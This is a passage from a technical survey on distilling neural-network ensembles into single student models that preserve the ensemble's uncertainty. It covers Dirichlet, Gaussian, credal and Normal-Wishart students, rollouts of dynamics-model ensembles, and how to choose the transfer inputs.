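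The weak results for two baselines are suspicious. In Park and colleagues' own CIFAR-100 experiments, the flow student and a proxy-Dirichlet student both reached 76.1% accuracy, with ECEs of 5.6% and 8.4%. Those experiments used a different teacher, a student whose main network had the same architecture as the members, and 1,000 passes through the data instead of 200. The smaller student can't fully explain the drop, because the Gaussian student did well at the same size. Park and Lee's Hydra also had linear heads, although Tran and colleagues had found that deeper heads preserve more disagreement. The ranking is best treated as provisional until someone else repeats the comparison with each method properly tuned.

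Park and Lee also fine-tuned four copies of the language model RoBERTa with LoRA and distilled them into the smaller DistilRoBERTa. The table gives the ECE on three yes-or-no tasks.

| Task | Teacher | Separate small networks | Hydra | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 17.7% | 13.1% | 23.3% | 9.7% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 4.8% | 9.8% | 11.8% | 10.7% |
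| WiC (does a word have the same sense in both?) | 9.1% | 16.7% | 26.3% | 16.0% |

The Gaussian student beat Hydra on all three tasks and was about level with the separate small networks, but these are weak models. On WiC, the Gaussian student's NLL was 0.77, worse than the 0.69 a model would score by always answering 50%. On RTE, the student was better calibrated than its teacher but 8 percentage points less accurate, so a low ECE doesn't mean that a student has copied its teacher well.

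None of these calibration figures measures disagreement on OOD inputs. An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer, using mutual information to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from images from three other datasets, with results given as AUROCs.

| Model | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 94.0% | 86.0% | 94.0% |
| Separate small networks | 90.9% | 80.0% | 79.6% |
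| Hydra | 71.8% | 66.4% | 67.1% |
| Proxy-Dirichlet | 84.3% | 84.3% | 84.6% |
| Gaussian | 93.6% | 83.6% | 82.9% |

The Gaussian student almost matches the teacher on SVHN, but it falls 11 points short on Tiny ImageNet, where the proxy-Dirichlet student does slightly better. Hydra is far behind on all three, as one would expect if its heads are too alike. These figures do not show whether the Gaussian student's scores were the right size. In a further experiment on "distribution shift", Park and Lee gave the same CIFAR-10 images new labels and retrained the last layer, which tests the student's features rather than its uncertainty about unfamiliar images.

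### Credal distillation

A credal set is a convex set of probability vectors, so it contains every weighted average of its members. It represents which predictions are plausible without giving some more weight than others. *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2025) builds one from the lowest probability lₖ and the highest probability uₖ that any ensemble member gives to class k. The set contains every probability vector within these bounds.

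Probability bounds can easily represent the three-class ensemble that no Dirichlet could fit. Half its members output (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and half output (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), so the lower and upper bounds are 5% and 90% for each of the first two classes, and both are 5% for the third.

To get a single prediction, Wang and colleagues start every class at its lower bound and move each one the same fraction β of the way up its interval, so that the probabilities sum to 1:

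pₖ = lₖ + β(uₖ − lₖ), with β = (1 − Σₖ lₖ) / Σₖ (uₖ − lₖ)

In the example, β is 0.85/1.7 = 0.5 and the prediction is (0.475, 0.475, 0.05). The student has 2K + 1 outputs: the K predicted probabilities, the K interval widths and β. Its loss is the cross-entropy of the prediction plus the squared errors of the widths and β.

The highest entropy of any vector in the set measures total uncertainty, and the lowest measures aleatoric uncertainty. The gap between them measures epistemic uncertainty. In the example, entropy is highest at the prediction (0.857 nats) and lowest at either member's output (0.394), so the gap is 0.463, which is also the ensemble's mutual information.

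Mutual information and the credal entropy gap usually differ, because the credal bounds depend only on the most extreme members. Suppose that in a two-class task, nine members give a class 90% and one gives it 50%. Mutual information is 0.043 nats, and it rises to 0.102 if the members split five and five, but the entropy gap is 0.368 in both cases. The bounds also tend to widen as members are added. For normally distributed outputs, the expected range is 2.3 standard deviations with five members and 4.1 with thirty, so an alarm threshold chosen for one size of teacher won't suit another. The entropy gap also shares mutual information's weakness on diffuse predictions. For members that output (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), it is again only 0.02.

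Wang and colleagues trained 15 networks on CIFAR-10 and formed 15 different five-member teachers from them. The table gives average results for VGG16, an older convolutional architecture, with SVHN as the unfamiliar dataset.

| Model | AUROC, epistemic | AUROC, total | ECE on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90.0% | 91.5% | 1.5% |
| Single network | – | 89.4% | 6.4% |
| Mean-distilled student | – | 91.1% | 6.9% |
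| Dirichlet student | 90.9% | 91.0% | 3.8% |
| Credal student | 93.6% | 92.5% | 6.7% |

The credal student is best at detection despite having a slightly worse ECE than a single network. It also beats its teacher, which a faithful copy would not do if both used the same epistemic score, but the teacher's score is mutual information and the student's is the entropy gap. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that converting an ensemble's outputs into credal sets, without any distillation, can substantially improve its epistemic scores. A fair test would therefore apply the entropy gap to the teacher too. The same paper notes that such a credal set still reflects only the disagreement from random initialisation, so the student can't gain information that its teacher lacks.

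The advantage also varies with the architecture. With a pretrained ResNet-50, the credal student scored 96.7%, compared with 89.5% for the teacher's mutual information and 94.9% for its total uncertainty. With a ResNet-18, it scored 88.7%, slightly below the 89.2% of a mean-distilled student.

Prediction takes about as long as with one ordinary network. The main obstacle is a large number of classes. Wang and colleagues expect problems with 100 or more, because most probabilities are then close to zero and the squared-error part of the loss could become unstable.

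### Choosing a student

The output format may matter less than the quality of the teacher. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many uncertainty methods on ImageNet in *probly* and found that credal sets and distributions over probabilities were both among the best at detecting unfamiliar images. In tests where models could decline to answer uncertain cases, they concluded that how the underlying ensemble was built mattered more than the representation. This evidence is only indirect for distillation, but it is a reason to choose a student mainly by its task and resource requirements.

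The proxy-Dirichlet student is the safest choice for thousands of classes, since Ryabinin and colleagues have trained it at that scale. For regression, the realistic options are a Gaussian or multi-head student. The last column of the table shows whether one sample or head behaves like a single ensemble member across many inputs, which matters when each prediction feeds into the next, as in a simulation.

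| Student | Task | Cost of a prediction | What it represents | Consistent functions across inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-distilled | Classification or regression | One network | The average prediction | No samples |
| Dirichlet | Classification | One network | The average and one precision per input | No |
| Multi-head (Hydra) | Classification or regression | A shared body plus one head per member | Each member's output | Yes, one per head |
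| BatchEnsemble | Classification or regression | Memory of about one network, computation of several | Each member's output, often with too little disagreement | Yes, one per member |
| Gaussian | Classification or regression | About one network, plus cheap sampling | The mean and covariance of the outputs or logits | Yes, one per random draw |
| Flow matching | Classification so far | One network, plus 3–7 evaluations of a small network per sample | Any shape of spread on a single input | No |
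| Credal | Classification with few classes | About one network, plus a small optimisation to find the entropies | The lowest and highest probability of each class | No |

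## Distilling ensembles that predict continuous outcomes and system dynamics

Many networks perform regression, which means they predict a quantity, such as the distance to an object or the next position of a robot, instead of a class. The members of a regression ensemble also disagree on unfamiliar inputs, but researchers usually measure the uncertainty with variance instead of entropy.

### Splitting the variance

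Each member m of a regression ensemble typically outputs a normal distribution. Its mean μₘ is the prediction, and its variance σₘ² is the noise that the member expects around it. With μ̄ for the average of the means, the variance of the whole ensemble's prediction is

Var(y) = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The average noise variance represents aleatoric uncertainty. The variance of the members' means measures their disagreement, which represents epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five members predict the next position of a cart, and each predicts a noise variance of 0.01.

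| Input | Members' means | Average noise variance | Variance of the means | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the training data | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| Far from it | 0.2, 0.9, 1.6, 2.1, −0.3 | 0.01 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

The regression version of mean distillation fits one normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ², to the mixture of the members' distributions. Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation*, work out the KL divergence between the two. Up to a constant, it is

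L = [(1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ̄)² + (μ̄ − μ)²] / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

The two kinds of variance appear in this loss only as a sum. The best student has μ = μ̄ and σ² equal to the total variance. Far from the data, it therefore outputs a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.782. It would output the same values if all five members predicted a mean of 0.9 and a noise variance of 0.782, so, as in classification, the student's output doesn't show how much the members disagree.

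Some planners merge the two parts of the uncertainty by design. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) replaces the mixture with a single normal distribution so that the planner does not have to sample ensemble members. This is reasonable when a planner needs only the total uncertainty, and the two parts can still be computed from the ensemble.

### Normal-Wishart students

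Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues (2020), in *Regression Prior Networks*, extend the Dirichlet student to regression. Their student outputs a Normal-Wishart distribution, which is a distribution over normal distributions. For a single predicted quantity it has four parameters: m, L, κ and ν. Sampling a member from it takes two steps:

1. Draw the inverse noise variance λ = 1/σ² from a Wishart distribution with scale L and ν degrees of freedom. With one output, this is a gamma distribution.
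2. Draw the member's mean μ from a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1/(κλ).

Both kinds of uncertainty then have simple formulas:

- Expected noise variance: 1/[L(ν − 2)]
- Variance of the means: 1/[κL(ν − 2)]

The parameter κ is therefore the ratio of noise to disagreement. For the cart it would be 0.01/0.004 = 2.5 near the data and 0.013 far from it. The parameter ν describes how closely the members agree about the noise level.

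Training maximises the probability of the members' means and variances under the student's distribution, just as the likelihood loss does for a Dirichlet. It also needs a form of annealing. At temperature T, each member's mean becomes

μₘ → [2μₘ + (T − 1)μ̄] / (T + 1)

and the variances change in the same way. At T = 10 the members keep only 18% of their distance from the average, so the student learns the average first and the spread later, as T falls to 1.

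With several outputs, the single κ is restrictive because it forces the covariance of the means to equal the noise covariance divided by κ. Disagreement between members must therefore be largest for the noisiest output. Suppose the ensemble members also predict the cart's velocity, again with a noise variance of 0.01, and agree on it exactly. The best Normal-Wishart fit far from the data then has κ = 0.026 and gives position and velocity a disagreement of 0.386 each. That is half the real disagreement about position, while the real disagreement about velocity is zero. Giving each output its own Normal-Wishart distribution avoids the problem but loses any correlation between outputs.

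In its largest test, *Regression Prior Networks* distills a five-member ensemble that estimates depth at every pixel of a single photograph. The test uses two datasets, NYU for indoor scenes and KITTI for roads.

| Model | NLL, NYU | NLL, KITTI | Root mean squared error, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.74 | 2.98 | 3.55 |
| Teacher | 0.76 | 1.94 | 3.36 |
| One normal distribution fitted to the mixture | 9.11 | 3.27 | 3.94 |
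| One normal distribution per member | 8.48 | 2.30 | 3.45 |
| Normal-Wishart student | −1.47 | 1.42 | 3.37 |

(NLL can be negative here because a probability density can exceed 1.) The Normal-Wishart student nearly matches the teacher's error and has a much better NLL, which a faithful copy would not have. Malinin and colleagues think the student overestimates the spread of the ensemble members because a Normal-Wishart distribution describes them poorly, and that this makes the student less overconfident. In a one-dimensional test that supports this explanation, the student's uncertainty was consistently higher than the teacher's, especially its estimate of noise outside the training range. The Dirichlet student had the same tendency.

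The depth experiments also revealed a weakness of variance as a score. Models trained on roads predicted very small depths for photographs of churches and bedrooms, and small depths came with small variances, so scores based on variance failed to flag these images. Mutual information doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, so it was not affected. Dividing the variance of the means by the noise variance also removes the dependence on scale, and gives 0.4 for the cart near the data and 77 far from it.

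### Distributions over any output, and Hydra for regression

The framework of Lindqvist and colleagues is more general because its student predicts a distribution over whatever numbers a member outputs. The student is trained to maximise the probability of the members' outputs. A regression member outputs a mean and a raw number that a fixed function turns into a variance. The student models each of these two numbers with an independent normal distribution, so it needs four outputs for one predicted quantity. Disagreement about the mean has its own parameter and no longer depends on the noise. This student could represent the cart with an uncertain position and a known velocity.

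In a test on a noisy sine curve, ten ensemble members trained on inputs between −3 and 3. The student trained on the members' outputs for inputs between −5 and 5 and preserved both kinds of uncertainty. Because the student had targets even beyond the range of the teacher's data, the test doesn't show how it behaves where it has none. On five small tabular datasets, the student's errors were close to the teacher's but its NLL was worse. For power plant output, for example, the student's NLL was 3.67 and the teacher's was 3.10. Lindqvist and colleagues scored only total uncertainty on these datasets, and training sometimes diverged.

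Hydra needs little change for regression. Head m outputs a mean aₘ and a variance vₘ, and the loss is the average KL divergence from each member's normal distribution to its head's:

L = (1/M) Σₘ { ½ ln(vₘ/σₘ²) + [σₘ² + (μₘ − aₘ)²] / (2vₘ) − ½ }

The formula that Tran and colleagues print has a stray minus sign before the squared error, so code that copied it would reward errors.

The loss penalizes identical heads more heavily here than in classification. If all the heads gave the same output, their loss for the cart would be at least ½ ln(0.014/0.01) = 0.17 nats near the data and 2.2 nats far from it. The corresponding minimum for the two confident classifiers in the earlier example was only 0.0003 nats. Disagreement between regression members is easy to learn whenever it is a fair fraction of the noise, even if their predictions differ little in absolute terms.

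Tran and colleagues used nine tabular datasets to compare Hydra with a student that outputs one normal distribution. Hydra had the better (lower) NLL on eight, but the benefit varied widely. On ship engine data, Hydra scored −7.20, the simpler student −6.43 and the teacher −7.60, so Hydra closed two thirds of the gap between the simpler student and the teacher. On yacht data, the scores were 0.35, 0.38 and −0.16, so it closed about 6% of the gap. They did not report how much Hydra's heads disagreed. In the depth experiments above, the student with one normal distribution per member used the same idea as Hydra and did poorly. Malinin and colleagues attribute this to the student's limited capacity, the same objection that Ryabinin and colleagues raised for classifiers.

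### Ensembles of dynamics models

A learned dynamics model, such as the world models in Khan and Šiljak's tests, predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action. Feeding each prediction back in as the new current state produces a rollout, a simulated sequence of many future states. A controller can use rollouts to compare plans without trying them on real hardware.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, which made ensembles a common choice for this task. PETS trains five networks on different bootstrap samples, and each network outputs a normal distribution over the next state. At every time step, the controller proposes many action sequences, simulates each one with 20 random rollouts, and carries out the first action of the best sequence. On a simulated running robot,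 PETS needed 8 and 125 times fewer samples, respectively, than two leading methods that learn without a dynamics model.

Other methods use the disagreement itself. In offline reinforcement learning, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) learns from a fixed set of recordings, so nobody can correct the dynamics model by collecting more data. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, adapt an earlier method called MOPO, which replaces the reward r with

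r − λu

where u is the disagreement at the current state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They tested it on a four-legged robot. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in simulated rollouts by exploiting the model's errors, then failed under the real dynamics. With λ at 2 or above, it became too cautious.

For exploration, *SOMBRL* (2025) adds disagreement to the reward instead of subtracting it, which sends the agent to states where more data would help. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) ends each rollout once disagreement passes a threshold, and describes a unicycle robot that learned to race this way from 11 minutes of real driving.

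How much computation distillation would save depends on where the ensemble runs. PETS runs it at every control step, so a smaller student would speed up the deployed system. In offline reinforcement learning, usually only the policy is deployed, so distillation would save computation during training, though the savings could still be large. For example, *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains a pool of 100 separate dynamics models and draws a smaller ensemble from it for the rollouts.

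### Sharing weights instead of distilling

No published experiment appears to distil an ensemble of dynamics models while preserving the disagreement among its members. Recent work instead trains models with shared weights directly on the recorded data. Li and colleagues use a recurrent body with five heads, and *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) trains each head of a similar model on its own bootstrap sample.

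World models that predict images are often too large to train several times. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses a single world model and trains a small separate ensemble to predict its internal state. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) estimates the variance of an ensemble with one network. That variance would be enough for a penalty or a threshold, but not for simulating individual ensemble members.

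*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested the model that Li and colleagues released. The disagreement among the model's heads ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but it was too small even one step ahead, partly because the heads share a body.

Singh also found that the heads' noise estimates had collapsed. The released code draws a random sample μ + σε from each head and penalises its squared distance from the true next state y. On average this loss is

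(y − μ)² + σ²

which is lowest at σ = 0, however noisy the robot is. A team should therefore check the teacher's noise variance against held-out errors before distilling it. Singh's evidence comes from one robot and ten recordings of 20 seconds each, and no policy was trained to see what the errors would cost.

### How disagreement grows over a rollout

A penalty or a stopping rule needs only the ensemble's disagreement at each state. A safety check may also need an estimate of how far off the predicted position could be after 100 steps. This is harder to estimate, and the result depends on how the rollout handles the ensemble members.

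Suppose a noise-free system moves by d at every step, and member m predicts d + bₘ, where the errors bₘ have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s across the members. If a rollout follows member m throughout, the same error occurs at every step, so the total error after T steps is T·bₘ, which has a standard deviation of T·s. If the rollout picks a member at random at each step, the T errors are independent and their variances add to T·s², so the standard deviation of the total is only √T·s. A rollout can also give every member the ensemble's average prediction as its next input. The members then start each step from the same state, so the standard deviation of their predictions stays at s however long the rollout is.

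| Treatment of the members | Spread after T steps | With s = 1 cm and T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one member throughout | T·s | 1 m |
| Pick a new member at each step | √T·s | 10 cm |
| Feed every member the average | s | 1 cm |

Picking a new member at each step therefore understates the spread tenfold at 100 steps. The released code instead feeds in the average. Singh found that with this method, the true value at 100 steps fell within one standard deviation of the prediction only 4.6% of the time, compared with 68% for a calibrated normal distribution. Letting each member follow its own predictions raised this to 33%. The remaining shortfall is consistent with Singh's finding that the members already disagreed too little at the first step.

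Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, describe the same problem for Gaussian processes. One of their examples is

xₖ₊₁ = 0.95xₖ + θ + wₖ

where wₖ is noise and θ is an unknown constant. Drawing a new θ at each step, as many established methods implicitly do, led to "a significant underestimation of the resulting uncertainty". This system pulls itself back towards a resting point, so the error can't grow forever. The spread due to θ levels off at 20 times its standard deviation if θ stays fixed, and at 3.2 times if it changes at each step. The understatement is then about sixfold however long the rollout is.

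A real member's drift error varies along the path. If it changes sign often, much of it cancels and the spread grows more slowly than T·s. Hewing and colleagues show the limiting case, in which errors at successive states are unrelated and redrawing is correct. The tenfold figure therefore applies when errors persist, as they would if a member had learned the wrong friction or mass.

Redrawing members understates how uncertain the ensemble is about the outcome, but it also overstates the system's own randomness, as Frauenknecht and colleagues claim. If the drift example also has noise with a standard deviation of s per step, the system's own randomness has a standard deviation of 10s after 100 steps. Redrawing gives 14s because it turns disagreement between members into extra noise, while following one member at a time gives about 100s. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*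 (2025) proposes correcting the overstated randomness by estimating the noise and the disagreement separately.

Redrawing remains common partly because it works well for training policies. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018) found that picking a random member at each step was the most robust choice, while keeping one member for a whole episode let the policy overfit to individual members. Chua and colleagues found that the choice between the two made little difference to rewards. Neither result is much evidence about calibration. The direction of the calibration error also isn't guaranteed in a complicated system. *HopCast* (2025) reports that fitting one normal distribution to all the predictions at each step, then sampling from it, gave intervals that were too wide.

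Following one member does not help if the rollout wrongly drifts back to familiar states. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied world models that predict a compressed internal state learned from images. Rollouts that began in unfamiliar states tended to move towards well-known regions of this internal space. As they did, disagreement fell, even though the predictions were still far from the real system's behaviour. In a comparable model that worked directly on physical measurements, error and disagreement rose together.

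### Students that can follow one member

Like a Dirichlet student, a Normal-Wishart student describes each input separately. Sampling at every step therefore produces the √T growth, even if the student matches the teacher perfectly on every input. Lindqvist and colleagues' student has the same limitation.

A partial fix for a single predicted quantity is to draw one standard normal number ε at the start and use m + ε·√Var(μ) as the prediction at every step. In the drift example, this gives exactly T·s. But it assumes that a member that predicts high in one state predicts high in all of them, so it overstates the spread when the members' errors partly cancel.

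Of the students compared earlier, the multi-head, BatchEnsemble and Gaussian ones avoid this problem if a rollout keeps the same head, member or random draw throughout. Hewing and colleagues simulate Gaussian processes in nearly the same way as the Gaussian student, multiplying fixed functions of the state by weights drawn once. In their simple examples, ten functions gave results almost indistinguishable from exact simulation, but they expect complex applications to need hundreds or thousands. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) reviews this and other ways of sampling whole trajectories, and notes that exact sampling becomes impractical over long horizons.

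A head that can follow a member may still copy it poorly. If the heads reproduce only half of the differences in drift between members, the spread after 100 steps is also half what it should be. An error that all the heads share adds up without causing disagreement, so a shared error of 1 mm per step puts every rollout 10 cm off after 100 steps.

Nobody appears to have measured either effect in a distilled dynamics model. Doing so would take fairly little compute on the small simulated robots that PETS used. One could distil the ensemble into a multi-head student and a Gaussian student, start rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states, and compare each student's spread at 100 steps with that of the original ensemble when each member follows its own predictions.

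## Choosing the inputs on which the student learns from the teacher

Every student described so far learns from targets that the teacher supplies only for the transfer inputs. If the ensemble members agree on all of these inputs, the targets contain no disagreement for the student to copy, whatever its output format. Most of the experiments above reuse the teacher's training set, which is convenient and requires no new data but is a poor choice for preserving disagreement.

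### Agreement on the training set

Nam and colleagues found that ensemble members disagree much less on training images than on test images, although both come from the same distribution. The members have fitted the training images almost perfectly, so they give nearly identical outputs on them.

A student trained on the ensemble's training images learns that the members agree on such images. It cannot distinguish images the members have memorised from new ones, so it predicts the same agreement on new images and understates disagreement even on in-distribution test images.

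The members of some teacher ensembles disagree little on any input. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) describes a proxy-Dirichlet student that sorts encrypted network traffic into 100 services. It was the worst model in the comparison at detecting unknown services by the energy score, which is usually computed from the sum of the exponentiated logits. For a Dirichlet student, that sum is essentially the precision, so the score depends on the disagreement copied from the teacher. The paper attributes the result to the teacher having "little epistemic signal to distil", because its individual members detected unknown services almost as well as the whole ensemble (within 0.015 in AUROC, on a scale from 0 to 1). This is indirect evidence, since networks can be equally good detectors and still disagree about individual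 inputs. Computing the teacher's average mutual information on the transfer inputs before training would show directly whether the members disagree, and it requires only the member outputs already needed for distillation.

### Far from the transfer inputs

The distillation loss is an average over the transfer inputs. Two students whose outputs match on all of these inputs have the same loss, even if one outputs high uncertainty on every other input and the other outputs none. On those other inputs, the student's behaviour depends on its architecture, its starting weights and when training stops.

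The result can still be useful by luck. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports cases in which a Dirichlet student quantified uncertainty better than its teacher, and attributes them to early stopping or to the regularising effect of the Dirichlet output. This improvement does not come from the teacher, so there is no particular reason to expect it on another task.

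Malinin and colleagues show that a student distilled only on the ensemble's training data can be overconfident away from that data. Their data are points in the plane that form three spiral arms, one per class, with noise that increases towards the outside. They trained 100 networks on 3,000 points and distilled them into a Dirichlet student using the same points. Near the data, the student separated the two kinds of uncertainty correctly, with high aleatoric uncertainty where the arms overlap. Farther out, the map of its epistemic uncertainty had "dark holes", regions where this uncertainty was low despite the lack of nearby training points.

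Malinin and colleagues do not explain why the holes form, but the exponential in the Dirichlet student's output is a plausible cause. Many networks use ReLU activations, so their logits eventually change linearly along any straight line leading away from the data. If any logit rises along that line, the precision α₀ = Σₖ exp(zₖ) grows exponentially. A logit that rises by 1 per unit of distance multiplies its concentration by 2.7 per unit, so mutual information soon falls to almost nothing. If all the logits fall, the precision shrinks and the student's uncertainty is high. If this explanation is right, whether a direction leads into a hole depends on slopes that the training points barely constrain.

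The repair was to sample a thick ring of points around the spirals, well away from the training data, and query the ensemble there too. After training on the original points and the ring together, the student's epistemic uncertainty was high in the outer region, as the ensemble's was. The error rates show how little this cost:

| Model | Error without the ring | Error with the ring |
|---|---|---|
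| Average single network | 13.21% | – |
| Ensemble of 100 | 12.37% | – |
| Mean-distilled student | 12.39% | 12.41% |
| Dirichlet student | 12.47% | 12.50% |

The test set has 3,000 points, so the Dirichlet student's increase amounts to about one extra mistake.

This is good evidence that the holes appeared because the student had no targets there, not because the Dirichlet output couldn't represent the ensemble's uncertainty. It is weaker evidence of how well the fix worked, because Malinin and colleagues judged it by looking at the maps and didn't measure how closely the student matched the ensemble. The loss also doesn't constrain the student beyond the ring's outer edge.

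### A bound based on the nearest transfer input

In their work on Gaussian distillation, Park, Lee and colleagues prove a result about how far the student can be trusted between and beyond its transfer inputs. They treat the ensemble members as random draws from a Gaussian process. At any input x, that process gives a distribution of predictions p*ₓ, and the student gives its own estimate p̂ₓ. The error is the L1 distance between the two densities:

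d(x) = ∫ |p̂ₓ(z) − p*ₓ(z)| dz

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they don't overlap at all. With x₁ for the transfer input nearest to x, the bound is

d(x) ≤ d(x₁) + C‖x − x₁‖

The proof goes from the student at x to the teacher's distribution at x in three steps:

1. Move from the student's distribution at x to its distribution at x₁. If the student is Lipschitz, meaning that its outputs change by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, this adds at most L‖x − x₁‖.
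2. Switch from the student to the teacher at x₁, which adds d(x₁).
3. Move back from x₁ to x along the teacher's distribution, which adds at most another L‖x − x₁‖.

Adding the three steps gives the bound, with C = 2L. Only the middle step depends on the Gaussian method. The other two would work for any student and teacher whose predicted distributions change at a limited rate.

For an input close to a transfer input on which the student fits well, the bound guarantees that the student has roughly the right spread as well as the right mean. But d cannot exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative once its right-hand side reaches 2. Suppose the error at the nearest transfer input is 0.1 and C is 4. At a distance of 0.1 from that input, the error is at most 0.5. At a distance of 0.475 or more, the bound allows any error, including that of a student that is certain where the ensemble members completely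 disagree.

In practice nobody knows C, and it may be large. If two normal distributions have the same standard deviation s and their means differ by a small amount δ, the L1 distance between them is about 0.8δ/s, which grows faster with δ when s is smaller. C therefore has to be large if the members nearly agree anywhere, as they do on data they have memorised.

The guarantee also requires suitably chosen student networks, and it holds only with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of members grows, but the teachers in the paper's experiments had between 4 and 50 members. It compares the student with the process that produced the members, which may itself be confidently wrong. The bound no longer rules out failure far away, but this does not show that students do fail there.

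### Held-out and unlabelled data

Park, Lee and colleagues conclude from the distance term that transfer inputs should resemble the inputs the student will receive, because that shortens the typical distance from those inputs to the nearest transfer input. They suggest using held-out data from the same distribution as the training set, which also avoids the problem of memorised examples.

They tested this on the Boston housing data with a Gaussian student. They trained the teacher on half of the data outside the test set and held back the other half. They also tried mixup, which blends two randomly chosen examples into one.

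| Transfer inputs | Root mean squared error | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's training data | 3.23 | 2.63 |
| Blends of training data | 3.59 | 2.80 |
| Held-out data | 2.88 | 2.48 |
| Blends of held-out data | 3.18 | 2.61 |

Held-out data gave the best results, and blending made results worse for both sources. Using only 40% of the held-out inputs gave an error of 3.07, lower than the error from using the whole training set. More transfer inputs generally helped with either source.

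Data held out for distillation cannot be used to train the teacher. In the main experiment by Park, Lee and colleagues on the same dataset, the teacher learned from everything outside the test set and the student reused those inputs. That student's error was 2.67 (standard error 0.17), so holding out half the data probably hurt the student at least as much as it helped. They suggest using further validation data to find the best split.

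Distillation needs no labels, so using unlabelled data avoids the trade-off. The framework of Vadera and colleagues allows this by using a separate unlabelled input set, which can be the training inputs or a larger set. A hospital with 10,000 labelled scans and 200,000 unlabelled ones could train its teacher on all the labelled scans and distil on the unlabelled ones. This seems the obvious first step when such data exist. However, the housing figures measure predictions against true prices, so they do not directly show that the student copied more of the disagreement.

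### Auxiliary datasets

Held-out data from the training distribution can correct the student's uncertainty on familiar inputs but provides few targets for unfamiliar ones. Targets for unfamiliar inputs have to come from auxiliary inputs outside that distribution, such as the artificial ring around the spirals. For images, Malinin and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as auxiliary data for the student of a CIFAR-10 ensemble, and CIFAR-10 for the students of the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet ensembles. Trained with this auxiliary data, the Dirichlet students detected unfamiliar images about as well as their ensembles in most of the tests.

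The student learns from the ensemble's predictions on every auxiliary input, so nobody has to decide which of those inputs count as unfamiliar. A Prior Network trained without an ensemble needs that decision in advance, and its usual target for every input marked as unfamiliar is a flat Dirichlet. For example, CIFAR-100 contains buses and pickup trucks that resemble CIFAR-10's trucks. If the ensemble members agree on such a picture, a distilled student learns to reproduce that agreement, while a Prior Network that has the picture marked as unfamiliar still learns to predict a flat Dirichlet.

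The student can learn only the ensemble's behavior from auxiliary data, so the check on the teacher described earlier should include these data. If the members confidently agree on the wrong labels for a batch of auxiliary images, adding the batch trains the student to be confident on those images too. Fitting extra inputs also uses some of the student's capacity. That hardly mattered for the spirals, but Vadera and colleagues found that distillation quality can be very sensitive to capacity.

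### Random noise and output-diversified perturbations

When no suitable extra data exist, one can alter the training inputs until the ensemble members disagree. Adding Gaussian noise is the simplest way, but in Nam and colleagues' tests it left their disagreement almost unchanged.

The number of dimensions explains much of this. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers. A ten-class network's probabilities always sum to 1, so to a first approximation they respond to at most nine independent directions of change in the image. A random direction has on average 9/3,072, or 0.3%, of its squared length in those nine, so nearly all of the noise has no effect on the probabilities. Nam and colleagues similarly argue that images occupy a low-dimensional part of the input space and that random noise mostly points away from it.

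They instead use output-diversified sampling (ODS), a technique first developed for attacking classifiers, which works out from a member's own gradient how to change the image. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a training image x with label y, and pick one ensemble member r at random.
2. Draw a vector w with one random number between −1 and 1 for each class.
3. Compute the gradient of Σₖ wₖ pᵣₖ(x) with respect to the image, and scale it to length 1. Call the result ε. The probabilities pᵣₖ are those of member r at the distillation temperature.
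4. Form the altered image x̃ = x + ηε, where η is a small step size.
5. Run every ensemble member on x̃, and train each member of the student to match its own teacher there. A smaller part of the loss trains the student on the true label of the unaltered image.

The random vector w moves the chosen member's probabilities in an arbitrary direction, such as towards "cat" and away from "ship". The other members have similar but not identical gradients, so the same change to the image moves their probabilities differently. Nam and colleagues checked this assumption by computing ε from a network outside the ensemble, and the members' disagreement still rose. One gradient per image is therefore enough, which makes the method practical for large ensembles.

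### What the altered images teach the student

Training on slightly altered images makes the student learn how the members' predictions change as well as what they are. The relevant object is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. For a small change ε, member m's output is roughly

pₘ(x + ε) ≈ pₘ(x) + Jₘε

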